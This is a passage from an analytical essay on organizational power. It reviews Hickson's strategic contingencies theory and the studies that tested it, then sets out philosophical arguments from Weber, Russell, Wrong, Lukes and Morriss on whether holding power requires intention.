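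None of these steps involves intention. An observer with a plan of the brewery and enough time could in principle fill in every score without asking the engineers what they wanted. The theory allows that ambition or charm can make a difference, but the model that Nakano reproduces assumes, among other things, that people's personalities are equal, as is the degree to which departments cooperate or compete. A scheming head of accounting might therefore do better than the table suggests, and the theory would not explain why.

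### Whether position is enough

On the structural reading of the 1971 theory, a department's position in the work gives it the opportunity to gain power, but it also has to cope successfully with uncertainty. Two breweries might have identical layouts, with engineering departments that are equally central and equally hard to replace. If the engineers in one repair the machines and the engineers in the other mostly fail to, only the first department copes, and only the first should have much power.

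It is less clear how much a department actually has to cope to have power. The abstract of the 1971 paper relates power to a department's coping, whereas Hickson wrote in 1989 of its "capacity to cope". In a year when no machine broke down, the engineers would have nothing to repair but would still have the capacity, and the brewers would presumably still treat them with some respect. On the later wording, a department could have power for a long time without doing anything to earn it, provided it would cope if trouble came.

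In the theory, a department that fails to cope with an uncertainty gets no power from coping. Nakano argues that failure can also reduce the department's power, and that the loss is greater when the uncertainty is more serious. A marketing department that promised to stop a fall in sales and did not might end up with less influence than if nobody had given it the task. Nakano adds that a department's standing depends on how well it can present the uncertainties it has handled as large and its failures as small. That would be an obvious use for strategy, although a department may also gain a flattering reputation by luck.

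Success can also reduce a department's power once its methods become routine. A maintenance schedule or a long-term supply contract may remove the uncertainty. Written job descriptions and instructions leave the uncertainty in place but make it easier for someone else to deal with. Nakano objects that a routine weakens a department only when others can use it too, and that departments try to keep their routines to themselves. The tobacco factory's maintenance workers similarly hid the machine plans. But a method can also stay inside a department because nobody outside has asked about it. The department remains hard to replace in either case, and the reason plays no part in the theory.

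A department can cope with uncertainty without the kind of intention that the strategic reading requires. An engineer who repairs a pump normally means to repair it, but she need not mean to make the bottlers depend on her. Her department gets the same score for coping whether or not she intends that.

Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, come closer to saying that position is enough. They argue that a department's power comes from its place in the organization-wide flow of work rather than from the balance of its exchanges with each of the other departments, and they report findings that support this. But that flow depends on people doing the work, so a department that stopped doing its part would soon lose its place.

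### What "control" means

Under the fourth hypothesis, departments that control contingencies have power, and "control" can be read in at least two ways. A department might control a contingency simply because its work affects other departments, or only if it could withhold or vary that work and so make things better or worse for them.

The definition of a contingency supports the weaker meaning, because it requires only that one department's work be *affected* by another's. So does the team's view of coping, in which a department controls a disturbance by keeping it from reaching anyone else. But in a passage Clark quotes, departments acquire power by "exchanging control of strategic contingencies one for the other", and a department can hardly exchange something it cannot withhold. Clark complains that the paper never explains how this exchange works.

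On the weaker meaning, the theory can still explain why a storm in the North Sea has no power over a sales department. The storm affects shipments, but it creates an uncertainty instead of coping with one. A sea wall is harder for the theory to rule out. If it keeps floods out of a chemicals company's only warehouse, it absorbs shocks that would disrupt everybody's work, and nothing else could replace it at short notice. Yet nobody would say that the wall has power over the sales department. Hickson's theory excludes the wall only because it applies to social units, and that looks more like a limit on what the theory covers than an explanation of why the wall has no power.

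In the stronger sense, the wall does not control the contingency because it cannot do anything else. Control in this sense requires some freedom to act differently, but it still does not require intent. The customs clerks could let files pile up even if the idea had never occurred to them, so they would control the contingency in this sense too. None of the theory's variables measures this freedom. Engineers with a legal duty to repair machines in a fixed order would get the same scores as engineers who could choose the order.

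The weaker meaning also raises a problem for the fourth hypothesis, which is nearly true by definition if controlling a contingency means affecting what other departments can do and power means determining what they do. The hypothesis makes a substantive claim only if power extends to other matters. It would then predict, for example, that engineers who keep the bottling line running will also have a say in the price of the beer. Other managers might listen because the engineers could stop the line, or because the managers know they depend on the engineers and don't want to annoy them. The second explanation requires someone to be aware of the dependence, though not necessarily the engineers.

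Dulz's 1976 thesis, *Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty, Task Interdependence and Their Relationship to Subunit Power*, provides some evidence for the weaker meaning. Dulz surveyed the chief executive and the heads of sales, manufacturing and engineering in each of twelve manufacturing firms. The more these managers saw a department as affecting others through its tasks, the more power they thought it had. Whether it affected the others more than they affected it made no significant difference. But the same 48 people judged both influence and power, so a manager who thought well of engineering could have rated it high on both.

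The weaker meaning fits the 1971 variables better, and most of the theory requires only that meaning. Still, the language of exchange suggests that the team sometimes thought of departments as bargainers, and the paper does not settle whether a department could have power without anything to bargain with.

### Who decides what matters

The sociologist Stewart Clegg began a doctorate under Hickson in 1971. Hickson intended him to replicate and extend the new theory, but Clegg became one of its best-known critics. In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, Clegg argues that it is really a theory of managerial influence within a context of power that it takes for granted.

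The brewery illustrates the objection. Production has the highest immediacy because a day without beer counts as a disaster. That is because the owners want to sell beer, and perhaps because they refused to pay for a larger warehouse. If they decided to sell the company instead, a missing set of accounts might worry them more than a stopped bottling line. Somebody has decided what the organization is for and which interruptions it can tolerate, and the theory takes those decisions as given. The passage about exchange places the departments "under the normative regulation of the encompassing social system", as if everyone had already agreed on the rules.

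In *Doing power work*, Clegg describes a building site where he once worked as a labourer for a group of joiners. Their agreement said that joiners should not work in inclement weather, but nobody had defined "inclement". One cold day, as a little snow fell, the team leader declared that the weather had turned, and they all went back to their hut. Their real grievance was that they were earning hardly any bonus because materials kept arriving at the wrong time, which they blamed on the project manager. The rule let them put pressure on him without starting a formal dispute.

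The joiners were presumably just as central and as hard to replace on other cold days, when they carried on working. A few flakes of snow led to a stoppage because a rule was vague and someone was willing to interpret it. Clegg also draws on political scientists who argued that power can keep an issue from coming up at all. For example, the brewery's department heads may argue about prices and budgets, and a researcher can record who wins, but perhaps none of them will ever suggest that the workers should elect the directors.

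A defender of Hickson's theory can reply that it addresses only which departments will have more say than others, given what an organization makes and what would interrupt its work. Clark reports that in Hickson's paper the three conditions depend on the organization's goals, outputs, technologies and markets. The theory can therefore account for owners' decisions that change the scores, as their switch to fresh beer did. Clegg has shown that the scores need an explanation, but not that departments with high scores lack power.

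This reply works well when somebody else sets the terms, but less well when a department helps to set them. Clark describes a study by Goldner of a company's industrial relations staff, who dealt with its unions. These staff repeatedly tried to persuade other managers not to take clauses of the union agreement literally. The agreement needed interpreting, and they were the people who could do it. The uncertainty they coped with was real, but part of it may have existed only because they had convinced everyone that the text did not mean what it appeared to mean. A score for coping would then partly measure influence that the department already had.

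So Clegg's criticism limits what the theory can explain, and it shows that deliberate choices often lie behind a department's position, though the department need not have made them. The brewery's owners may have known that a small warehouse would leave them vulnerable to breakdowns, while the engineers who benefited may never have been asked about it and may have thought of it, if at all, as a nuisance.

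## What studies show about power without intent

If coping and position are enough for power, brewery engineers who have never thought about their advantage should still have more say than the accountants. To test this properly, a researcher would have to find out both what people were trying to achieve and where they stood in the flow of work. The researcher could then exclude everyone who was trying to gain or keep an advantage, and check whether the people in better positions still had more power.

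Researchers have seldom collected both kinds of information.

### Departments in breweries and clinics

The Alberta team published its own test three years after the theory. In *Structural conditions of intraorganizational power*, Hinings, Hickson and colleagues (1974) compared the same four departments in each of seven breweries and packaging firms, 28 departments in all. They measured a department's power by its reputation for influence, its formal authority, and its part in actual decisions. These measures can differ, since a department with a reputation for great influence may have no part in setting the price of beer.

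Coping with uncertainty was the condition most closely associated with power, but the team could predict power better when it included the other conditions too. Hickson later wrote that the project had produced "clear results". He was not a neutral judge, but the results did favour the theory.

The sample was small, however: 28 departments of four kinds, with only seven of each. If production usually has the most say in a brewery, that may be because a stoppage there halts the supply of beer, or because people who run breweries tend to admire brewing. Seven production departments are too few to tell these explanations apart easily, since a researcher needs departments that differ a good deal from one another.

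The team also had no measure of intention, because the theory did not call for one. They showed that an observer can predict a department's power to some extent without knowing what its members want. This supports the structural reading, but it does not show that members' intentions make no difference. If every department in every brewery defended its position as hard as it could, the departments in the best positions would have the most means of defence and would end up with the most power. The scores would then look much the same as if no department had defended its position.

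Some evidence suggests that circumstances affect how hard departments try to influence others. Gresov and Stephens studied 295 management units in 46 divisions of one large organization to explain why some made more attempts than others to influence their neighbours. In their model, scarce resources and a weaker commitment to the status quo set off this activity among related units. A unit's own attempts then depend on how active the others are, and on communication, formal rules and uncertainty about coordination. The data strongly supported the model. It explains attempts, which may fail, rather than power. Still, if uncertainty affects how much departments try to influence others, a link between uncertainty and power could come partly from that effort.

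Another difficulty is that people who answer questionnaires may not separate uncertainty from immediacy, which the 1971 theory treats as a distinct condition. The managers in Dulz's study considered labour, materials and markets the most uncertain parts of their firms' surroundings. These parts also had the most immediate effects on the firm, and the managers rated them as highly uncertain regardless of how much they changed or how complex they were. So a manager who says that marketing deals with great uncertainty may partly mean that trouble with customers affects the firm quickly.

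A study published in 1988 tested the theory in nine small health-care clinics in Israel, which had 27 subunits between them. Some subunits were highly professionalized and others were not, so the researchers could check whether doctors have a lot of say in a clinic because people respect them, rather than because of their place in the work. Subunits had more power if they coped with uncertainty and if their work connected with that of many others. Once the researchers allowed for those two conditions, professionalization made no significant difference.

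Being hard to replace made no significant difference either, which is some evidence against Nakano's view that every condition is necessary. But 27 subunits are too few to rule out a modest effect. Subunits that cope well may also be hard to replace for that very reason, which would make the effects of the two conditions difficult to separate statistically. The researchers suggested that the way work flows through a clinic might explain the differences from earlier results, and they considered most of their results highly consistent with those from larger organizations in North America.

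The clinic study makes it less likely that the link between coping and power was peculiar to breweries or due to professional prestige. It separates position from intention no better than the Alberta study does. If a nurse coped with unexpected arrivals, her subunit would have received the same score whether or not she was thinking about her influence.

### Information, budgets and the favour of leaders

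Researchers who used the theory in 2007 added information to its usual conditions. They distinguished the information a unit produced from the information it conveyed, and measured power by reputation and by participation in decisions. Information affected a unit's power, partly through the kind of work the unit did. The unit's size mostly had no effect, nor did the number of employees in the whole organization.

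Crozier's maintenance workers protected their power by hiding information, whereas the customs office is useful to the planners because it passes information on. The 2007 result suggests that a unit can gain power through the information it conveys in its ordinary work, so its power need not all come from secrecy. But a unit can pass on most of what it knows and withhold the one thing that would let others manage without it, and a count of the information it conveys would not reveal this.

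Reputation is a rather weak measure of power, since people may call a department powerful because they have heard others do so. A 1997 study of libraries also measured the library's share of its institution's budget and its number of posts, which depend less on hearsay. Changes in automation and in the library's surroundings were associated with changes in the theory's conditions for power, and these in turn were associated with changes in the library's power. But an ambitious head librarian would also lobby for money and posts, so gains in either don't rule out strategic intent.

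Saunders put control at the centre of her test. She used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities to compare the original theory with a version in which control of contingencies is a moderating variable. In symbols, with P for a unit's power, C for its coping and K for its control, the modified idea for coping looks roughly like this:

P = a + bC + cK + d(C × K)

If d is positive, coping brings more power to units with more control. In the extreme case, b is zero and coping brings no power to a unit without control. The other conditions could each have a similar equation.

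The results partly supported the modified theory. This is some evidence that a department must control a contingency, and not merely affect it, to gain much power from coping. An admissions office that handles every surprise in student numbers but has to follow someone else's procedure might then have less power than its usefulness suggests. The evidence is limited, though, because the support was only partial and came from five universities. An office can also have control without intending anything, as the customs clerks could, so Saunders's revision distinguishes two parts of a unit's position but does not separate position from strategy.

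Some of a department's power may come from the leaders' priorities rather than from its own strategy or work. In a set of case studies, O'Byrne found that differences in power between departments varied with the context, and that closeness to the leaders mattered. People inferred from what leaders did and said which issues were critical to success, and this shared understanding came to justify the power of certain departments. A marketing department, for example, could gain power without doing anything if the chief executive kept asking about customers.

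### Whether power comes from earlier power

Most of these studies measure coping and power at about the same time, so researchers cannot tell which came first. An engineering department may be powerful because it copes well with uncertainty, or it may cope well because it already had the power to get the best staff and the newest tools.

Ran Lachman, who had worked on the clinic study, found in *Power from What?* (1989) that a subunit's earlier power predicted its later power better than the structural conditions did. This seems to weaken the structural reading. If powerful subunits stay powerful whatever happens to their work, they may be acting to keep their power, as the maintenance workers did when they hid the machine plans.

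Earlier power may also predict later power for more ordinary reasons. A department's reputation can outlast the facts behind it, so colleagues may keep deferring to engineering for years after the machines stop breaking down. Earlier power may also reflect earlier position. If engineering was central at both measurements, its earlier power already reflects most of the effect of being central, and a new centrality score can add little to the prediction. The structural conditions could then have originally caused nearly all the power and still predict it badly.

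Lachman's result is therefore better evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which power shifts soon after the scores change, whenever they change, than against the idea that power can arise without strategy. It gives reason to doubt that marketing would overtake engineering in power within a month of a brewery switching to fresh beer.

### Measuring what people do

Daniel Brass studied individual employees rather than departments. He mapped who passed work to whom, who talked to whom and who was friends with whom, and measured how critical each employee was to the work, how many alternative routes the work could take, and how central the employee was. These measures were strongly related to how influential both supervisors and other employees thought the person was. They were also related to who was later promoted to supervisor, which is a useful check on the ratings of influence.

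The networks differ in how much they reflect anybody's intentions. People choose their friends, sometimes with care, so influential employees may have used friendships to gain influence. An employer mostly decides who passes work to whom, so a person can be central in the workflow simply because of the job they were given. Brass found that centrality was related to influence in both networks, so the relationship may not depend on employees seeking influence. However, he did not assign people to jobs at random, and an ambitious employee may seek a job through which everyone's work has to pass.

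In a 1993 study, Brass and Marlene Burkhardt came closer to separating position from behaviour by measuring both. They recorded employees' positions in an organization's networks and how much each employee used tactics such as assertiveness, ingratiation and forming coalitions. They measured power by other people's opinions of each employee. Position and tactics were each related to power, even after allowing for the other. Roughly speaking, if two employees used these tactics to the same extent, the one in the more central position still tended to have more power.

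That is about what the structural reading predicts, and it counts against the idea that a good position matters only because it gives people better opportunities for office politics. The tactics also mattered, but a list of tactics is an imperfect guide to intention. It can include behavior that isn't strategic, since an employee who argues firmly for a new pump may simply want a pump that works. It can also miss strategies. A toolmaker who keeps the machine plans in his locker is using one, but he need not flatter anyone, raise his voice or form a coalition to do it. Some of what looks like the effect of position in such a study may therefore come from strategies that the researchers did not ask about.

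In *Changing Patterns or Patterns of Change* (1990), Burkhardt and Brass measured employees' networks and power before their organization introduced a new computer system and several times afterwards. Employees who adopted the system early gained more power and became more central in the networks than those who adopted it later.

This study is some of the better evidence that coping can bring power to people who lacked it. The new system made everyone's work harder to predict for a while, and the employees had not created that uncertainty to exploit it. Those who understood the system could help colleagues who did not, which gave those colleagues a reason to seek them out. The measurements also began before the change, which makes it less likely that power came first and coping followed.

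Early users may have learned the new system because they liked new systems or because they could see that colleagues would soon need help. Both groups would have become more central, so the increase doesn't show whether they wanted an advantage. To test whether intent matters, an organization would have to choose at random who received training first, then check whether people who had never wanted an advantage gained as much as the rest. Even then, motives could change during the study, since someone who learned the system out of curiosity might within weeks begin to enjoy being needed.

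Another way to measure intention is to make it part of the definition of power, as Rubin (1990) did in a dissertation comparing power with dependence and control of resources. Rubin gave most of the questionnaires to both members of each pair of people. The answers about six areas of power reflected a single factor, so Rubin combined them into one index. Most of the expected relationships held, but the measures of authority overlapped with those of power and dependence. Because this definition excludes anything unintended, such a measure can show how intended power relates to dependence but cannot detect unintended power.

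### Advantage in a laboratory network

People in an organization usually have some idea of who needs them, but researchers can remove that knowledge in a laboratory. In *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978), Karen Cook and Richard Emerson set up networks of four people who made deals with one another for profit. Some networks gave everyone equally good alternatives, while others gave one person better alternatives than the rest. Participants knew what their own possible deals were worth to them, but not their place in the network or, at first, how much anyone else was earning.

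The people with better alternatives got more, although they did not know they had an advantage and so could not have planned to exploit it. Emerson had written a few years earlier that "to have a power advantage is to use it", which is plausible if people can use an advantage without knowing they have it.

In a simpler network, invented for illustration, Ana can make a deal with Ben or with Carla, but Ben and Carla cannot deal with each other. Each deal gives the two people making it 24 points to divide, and Ana can make only one deal per round. All three follow the same rule. They start by asking for 12 points, then raise their request by one after a round in which they made a deal and lower it by one after a round in which they did not. Ana deals with whoever asks for less, and with Ben if he and Carla ask for the same amount. If Ana's request and the other person's add up to more than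 24, there is no deal.

| Round | Ana asks for | Ben asks for | Carla asks for | Ana's partner | Ana receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Ben | 12 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 11 | Carla | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 12 | None | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 11 | 11 | Ben | 13 |
| 5 | 14 | 12 | 10 | Carla | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 11 | None | 0 |
| 7 | 14 | 10 | 10 | Ben | 14 |
| 8 | 15 | 11 | 9 | Carla | 15 |

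After eight rounds Ana has 81 points, Ben 33 and Carla 30. Ana is no greedier or cleverer than the others, and she does not need to know that they have nobody else to deal with. She gradually asks for more because she is part of every deal, while Ben and Carla gradually ask for less because they keep being left out of deals.

*Actors' Responses to Outcomes in Exchange Networks* reports an experiment that tested this mechanism directly with people in five networks. Participants generally asked for more when others included them in deals and for less when others left them out. But the two responses differed in size, and they depended on participants' experience and position and on whether the network gave some positions a strong or a weak advantage.

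Whether Ana gains depends on how much Ben and Carla change their requests after each round. Suppose Ana asks for nothing in particular, picks Ben or Carla by tossing a coin, and accepts whatever her partner leaves her. If Ben and Carla still raise their requests by one point after a deal and lower them by one after missing out, the changes cancel out on average and Ana gains nothing. If missing out worries them more, so that they lower their requests by two points, each request falls by half a point per round on average. After ten rounds, they would leave Ana about 17 of the 24 points. She would gain this only because Ben and Carla want a deal and are afraid of losing it.

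Cook and Emerson's experiment shows that people can gain an advantage over others without knowing that they are in a position to do so, and so without a deliberate strategy for exploiting that position. But the participants, unlike the Ana who tosses a coin, were pursuing their own gains and would presumably take a better offer when they saw one. The experiment therefore does not show that people could gain an advantage without wanting anything.

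Later in the experiment, participants learned what the others had earned, and concern about fairness then restrained the use of power. Awareness of their advantage gave some people a reason to hold back, whereas one would expect awareness to increase an advantage that depended on it.

There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to a brewery or a customs office. First, Cook and Emerson varied people's alternatives rather than their ability to cope with uncertainty, so the experiment is evidence about substitutability much more than about the rest of the 1971 theory. Second, participants negotiated their deals, whereas a customs clerk usually handles each file without haggling with the salesperson, who may or may not do something for the clerk later.

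*Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* reports another laboratory experiment, which compared binding agreements with exchanges of favours. The researchers expected people with better alternatives to use their power less when exchanging favours. The results supported their reasoning and some of their specific predictions. The clerks might therefore gain less from their position than a trader would from the same one. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) review forty years of work on exchange networks and list emotions, trust, commitment, status and coalitions among the other influences on exchange. Departments that have shared a building for twenty years will have all of these.

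### Everyone in these studies wanted something

The laboratory participants wanted points, and the employees who learned the new computer system wanted at least to get their work done. The engineers in the Alberta breweries presumably wanted to keep their jobs and have a decent budget. Even a department that has never tried to gain an advantage consists of people who can take offence, return a favour or ask for something. Their colleagues know this, which may be part of why they defer to the department.

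These researchers' results make it plausible that people can gain power without planning to. But the researchers never observed anything that coped with an organization's uncertainty and had no aims at all, so their results don't show whether the brewers would still give engineering a say in the price of beer if nobody in engineering could ever want anything from them.

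## Whether holding power requires intending anything

Suppose researchers found that brewers gave a say in the price of beer to a department that could never want anything. A critic could reply that the department had no power, because having power requires wanting something. Both sides would agree about what had happened in the brewery, so more observation would not settle their disagreement about what power is.

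Philosophers and social theorists have argued for about a century over whether power requires intention. Their arguments are hard to apply to departments, partly because "requires intention" can mean several things.

### The argument that it does

The basic argument is that power is the ability to get what one wants, and only a being with aims wants anything, so a thing without aims has no power.

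Some of the best-known definitions of power support the opening premise. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, tied power to carrying out one's own will. Gabriel's *Macht* (2018) reproduces the German wording, which adds "even against resistance", so someone can hold power without meeting any resistance.

Weber was much less strict about where power comes from. He wrote that any personal quality or combination of circumstances might put someone in a position to impose his will. He could therefore accept that a brewery's engineers owe their power entirely to the flow of work, as long as that power helps them get something they want.

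The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power*, defined power as the production of intended effects. He thought this made power a matter of quantity. If two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. But Russell saw no exact way to compare the power of two artists who both want to paint good pictures and become rich, if one succeeds only in painting well and the other only in getting rich.

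The sociologist Dennis Wrong later changed Russell's definition to the capacity of some persons to produce intended and foreseen effects on others. "Capacity" allows for power that people have but do not use, which "production" seems to rule out. "Foreseen" excludes flukes. If someone wrote a rude letter to a central bank hoping to lower its interest rate, and the letter somehow worked, the effect would be intended but not foreseen, and nobody would say the writer had power over the bank.

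### What intention might be needed for

These definitions connect power with intention, but not all in the same way. The effect claim is that people exercise power only when they produce effects they intend. The agency claim is that only something able to form intentions can hold power, whether or not it has formed any. The ambition claim is that nobody holds power without intending to have it.

An engineer who wants a new pump and gets it meets the condition in the effect claim, because she intended to get the pump. But she may not have thought about having power at all, so she may not meet the condition in the ambition claim.

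The agency claim is the hardest of these to refute. If people can exercise power only by producing intended effects, and having power means being able to exercise it, then only something that can intend effects can have power. The ambition claim also implies the agency claim, because something that cannot intend anything cannot intend to have power. But the agency claim implies neither of the others, so showing that people often exercise power by accident, and often have it without wanting it, would not refute it.

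Weber, Russell and Wrong do not make the ambition claim. Of the two versions of the strategic reading, only the strong one comes close to that claim. The classic definitions therefore support the strong version less than their references to will and intention might suggest.

### Wanting something and getting it

The premise that power is the ability to get what one wants is hard to apply to people who want very little. Suppose two engineers do the same job in identical breweries. One wants a new pump and a seat on the pricing committee, and gets both. The other wants to be left alone, and usually is. If the second engineer would also have got the pump and the seat by asking, it seems wrong to say she has less power. Russell's method cannot compare the two because their desires differ.

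It would be better to define power by what people could get if they wanted it. In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021) allows for this definition by distinguishing the ability to bring about what someone actually intends from the ability to bring about what they might hypothetically intend. By the hypothetical definition, the contented engineer has as much power as her colleague.

This repair turns the argument into one for the agency claim. It now follows only that something that *could not* have aims lacks power. Something that merely has no aims may still have power, because it might acquire aims and then be able to achieve them.

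Lukes also insists that power is a capacity, and he calls treating it as nothing more than its use the "exercise fallacy". He thinks political scientists who equated power with winning decisions made this mistake, and Russell's word "production" encourages it. The matching "vehicle fallacy" is treating power as the resources used to exercise it. Lukes's example is the United States, which discovered in Vietnam that military superiority was not the same as power.

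The Alberta team measured a department's position and its power separately, so they did not simply equate the two. Hickson's theory might otherwise be suspected of the vehicle fallacy, mistaking a resource for power itself, because being hard to replace looks like a resource.

People can also get what they want by luck. Lukes and Haglund (2012), in *Power and Luck*, discuss an argument from rational choice theory, which explains politics by people's preferences and incentives. According to this argument, the distinction between power and luck makes a significant difference to who counts as powerful. Two invented employees of a city water department show why it might. One wants the city to keep its old pumping station. There is a 90% chance of this if she asks for it and an 88% chance if she says nothing. The other wants a new gauge on a mountain stream, with a 60% chance if he asks and a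 5% chance if he does not. She is more likely to get what she wants, but he has more to do with getting it. Writing O for the outcome, one can measure the difference each person makes as

P(O | the person tries to get O) − P(O | the person does not try)

This comes to 2 percentage points for her and 55 for him. The measure no longer counts having one's wants satisfied as power, but it still depends on trying, which only something with aims can do.

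### The official whose remarks become orders

A senior official in a transport ministry, just making conversation over lunch, remarks that the subsidy for a small ferry looks generous. An aide mentions this to the people who run the scheme. They cut the subsidy, and an island loses its Sunday sailing. Nobody tells the official, and something similar has already happened to a bus timetable.

Russell would presumably say that she has not exercised power over the islanders, because she did not intend them to lose a sailing. Weber's definition also excludes the case, because she was not carrying out her will. The case doesn't quite fit what he calls imperative control either, the probability that people will obey a given command, because she never gave the command that her staff obeyed.

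*Power* (2005), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that uses Wrong's definition, defends this answer with a story about two neighbours, A and B, who live on either side of a hedge. Whenever A comes out, B goes indoors, and a watching scientist concludes that A has power over B. A is surprised to hear this, because he was not wearing his glasses and had never noticed B. The notes call the scientist's conclusion silly and classify A's effect on B as influence. They use the story against Dahl, whose definition of power leaves out intention, and object that this omission produces "effects without causes".

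That complaint is mistaken, because A's coming out of the house causes B to go in whether or not A can see him. The lecture notes also come close to committing the exercise fallacy, since they define power as a capacity and then deny that anyone *has* power, as opposed to exercising it. Still, the story makes it seem odd to say that A has power, and a defender of unintended power should be able to explain why.

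This may be because the story leaves out B's reasons. He may be shy, or dislike A's whistling. The official's staff act as they do because they believe she wants the subsidy cut and could make trouble for them if they left it alone. Lukes calls this inactive power. People anticipate how a powerful person would react and adjust their behavior, as journalists do when they censor themselves under an authoritarian government. They can also misjudge what the powerful person wants, as the official's staff did when they deferred to a wish she didn't have.

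Lukes thinks people and organizations often affect others without intending to. Powerful people often cause others to defer to them without meaning to, pollsters can accidentally influence elections, and a company that raises its prices or decides where to invest can close off opportunities for people it has never heard of. He finds it implausible to deny that some of these effects show power.

Officials like this one may not be unusual either. The social psychologist Vanessa Bohns argues in Coaching for Leaders' *You Have More Influence Than You Think* that the people with the most influence over others may be especially oblivious to it, because power leads them to ignore other people's perspectives. getAbstract's *Learn Your Own Power*, which summarizes her book, recounts the case of a university basketball coach who introduced a drill in the style of strip poker and maintained that it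 was voluntary. Two players left the university and sued him. If Bohns is right, the effect claim has the awkward consequence that as people become more powerful and notice less of what they do to others, a smaller share of their effects would count as exercises of power.

The effect claim can be relaxed in several ways that still take the official's state of mind into account. White (1971), in *Power and Intention*, objects that the usual debate about intention overestimates how much people reason before they act. He proposes that someone exercising power normally needs only a favourable attitude to the effects. That would cover a manager who is pleased when a rival's project collapses, though he never planned the collapse. It does not cover the official, who has no attitude to a cut she has not heard of and might be upset if she had. White himself concluded that such a general criterion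 makes a precise analysis of power impossible.

Another possibility is to count effects that people foresee but don't intend. The opinion site OpEdNews attributes this view to both Wrong and Lukes. That is a reasonable reading of Wrong, who needed some way to deal with the side effects of intended actions, but Lukes also allows for effects that people failed to foresee, provided they could have foreseen them. The official could have asked what became of the ferry, so on Lukes's account the lost sailing can count.

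But suppose her aides became so good at hiding these things that she could not have found out. Lukes would then have to say that her remarks had stopped being exercises of power, even though they harmed the islanders exactly as much as before. Concealment seems relevant to whether anyone should blame her, but much less relevant to whether she has power over the islanders.

A defender of the effect claim can reply that everybody agrees the official has power over the ferry, since she could deliberately end the subsidy with one sentence. The lost sailing is evidence of that power, even if her lunchtime remark was not an exercise of it. This reply seems right, but it makes the effect claim a claim about the word "exercise". Someone can accept that claim and still agree that people hold power while intending nothing, and that others suffer the consequences.

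### The expert who does not know she is indispensable

Every spring a hydrologist forecasts how much water will reach a city's reservoirs. Engineers schedule repairs around her forecast, and the finance office uses it to set the price of water. The city cancelled its commercial forecasting service years ago, and nobody else can make the forecast. She believes that the engineers and the finance office still rely on that service and use her figures as a check, so she has never tried to gain anything from their dependence on her.

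Her managers do know. If she asked for an assistant, they would agree within the hour, and she would probably think they were being nice. So she can carry out her will, and Weber does not require her to know why. If she expects a reasonable request to succeed, she can also produce an effect that she intends and foresees. So she has power even under the definitions that tie it most closely to intention, although she never intended to have any, which is strong evidence against the ambition claim.

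Weber would not call the hydrologist's position authority, because she cannot give the managers orders that they feel bound to obey. He treats a monopolist's chance to dictate terms as a kind of economic "power", distinct from authority, and she has something like that chance. But she cannot dictate terms until she realizes she has it. For now, she can get what she would ordinarily ask for, which is much less than she could get by threatening to leave.

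The case is harder if the managers do not know either. Perhaps the person who cancelled the commercial service has retired, and everyone now believes it is still running. If the hydrologist asked for an assistant, she would get the usual answer that there is no money. She could still get one by resigning and letting the city discover what it had lost, but she has no reason to try that. She is like someone facing a locked safe without the combination. Some series of turns would open it, and in one sense she is able to make them, but it would be misleading to tell her that she can open the safe.

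Lukes distinguishes what a person can do only in the circumstances that actually exist from what she can do across a range of circumstances. The political theorist Peter Morriss calls the first "ableness" and the second "ability". The hydrologist can get hardly anything if we hold everyone's ignorance fixed, but a great deal if we allow for a single conversation with the finance office. Whether she has power now depends on which facts we are willing to vary, and people who disagree about her may simply be varying different ones.

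The hydrologist's advantage depends on what people know, not on what she intends, and she doesn't have to be the one who knows it. She gains the advantage when the managers understand how much they rely on her, much as Cook and Emerson's participants gained one without knowing they had it. The ambition claim may appeal to people partly because they confuse intention with knowledge, since a person who deliberately exploits an advantage has to know about it.

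### Whether only agents can hold power

The official and the hydrologist can both form intentions, so their cases don't test the agency claim. That is the claim that matters for anything incapable of wanting something.

The premise that only a being with aims wants anything gives the agency claim some support. The premise is hard to deny if "wants" has its ordinary meaning, but it is less clear who or what has aims. Lukes accepts that groups can hold power once they can act together, so an engineering department might qualify if its members could agree on something to ask for. One could also attribute an aim to anything with an inferred strategy, but the agency claim would then exclude much less.

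Another approach is to define power without reference to wants, and Lukes nearly does this. He thinks it best to define power in social life by agents' abilities to bring about significant effects, either by furthering their own interests or by affecting the interests of others, for better or worse. Affecting the interests of others does not require wanting anything. The definition excludes things that could never want anything only because it is limited to agents, and Lukes states that he will not attribute power to structures, relations or processes that cannot be characterized as agents.

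Lukes's reason is that saying someone exercised power also means holding them at least partly responsible for the result. That makes sense only if they could have acted differently and could have found out what would follow. In his example of housing in large cities, renters, lenders, developers and planners all pursue their own interests, and many people end up without a decent home although nobody planned it. Lukes treats this as a structural problem as long as no identifiable person or group could have made a difference, but he is willing to speak of power where a politician or a discriminating landlord could have.

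Morriss, on whose *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (2002) Lukes builds, gives a reason to doubt this argument. He agrees that power and responsibility are connected, but he calls the connection essentially negative. People can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked power, as someone with an alibi does. This implies that whoever is responsible had power, but not the converse, that whoever has power is responsible. Lukes needs the converse to exclude things that cannot be responsible for anything.

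Lukes replies that Morriss does not go far enough. Many influences contribute to any outcome, and to decide who is powerful we have to decide which of them deserve our attention. In his view, the powerful are those we can hold responsible for significant outcomes. This is persuasive if people ask about power in order to make demands on someone. The islanders, for example, cannot sensibly demand their sailing back from something that cannot consider the demand.

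Morriss lists other contexts in which people ask about power. In a practical context, they want to know what others can do for them or to them. An intelligence agency looking for someone to bribe needs to find people who want something. But islanders who only want to know what might make them lose another sailing do not need to find such people, and would do better to include causes that nobody can bribe or blame. In an evaluative context, people judge how a society distributes power. Morriss holds that someone can condemn a society for the suffering in it without showing that anybody intended or foresaw the harm. Lukes objects that people are often powerless because others deliberately keep them so. This is true, but it does not show that powerlessness always has this cause.

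Morriss still gives intention some role. He distinguishes affecting something, or altering it in some way, from effecting it, or bringing it about. For him, power is an ability to effect outcomes. The official's remark affected life on the island in many ways, but she has power over the ferry only if she can bring about a particular outcome, such as the end of the subsidy. Morriss treats this ability as a disposition, which concerns what would happen under various conditions, so she may have it without ever having used it.

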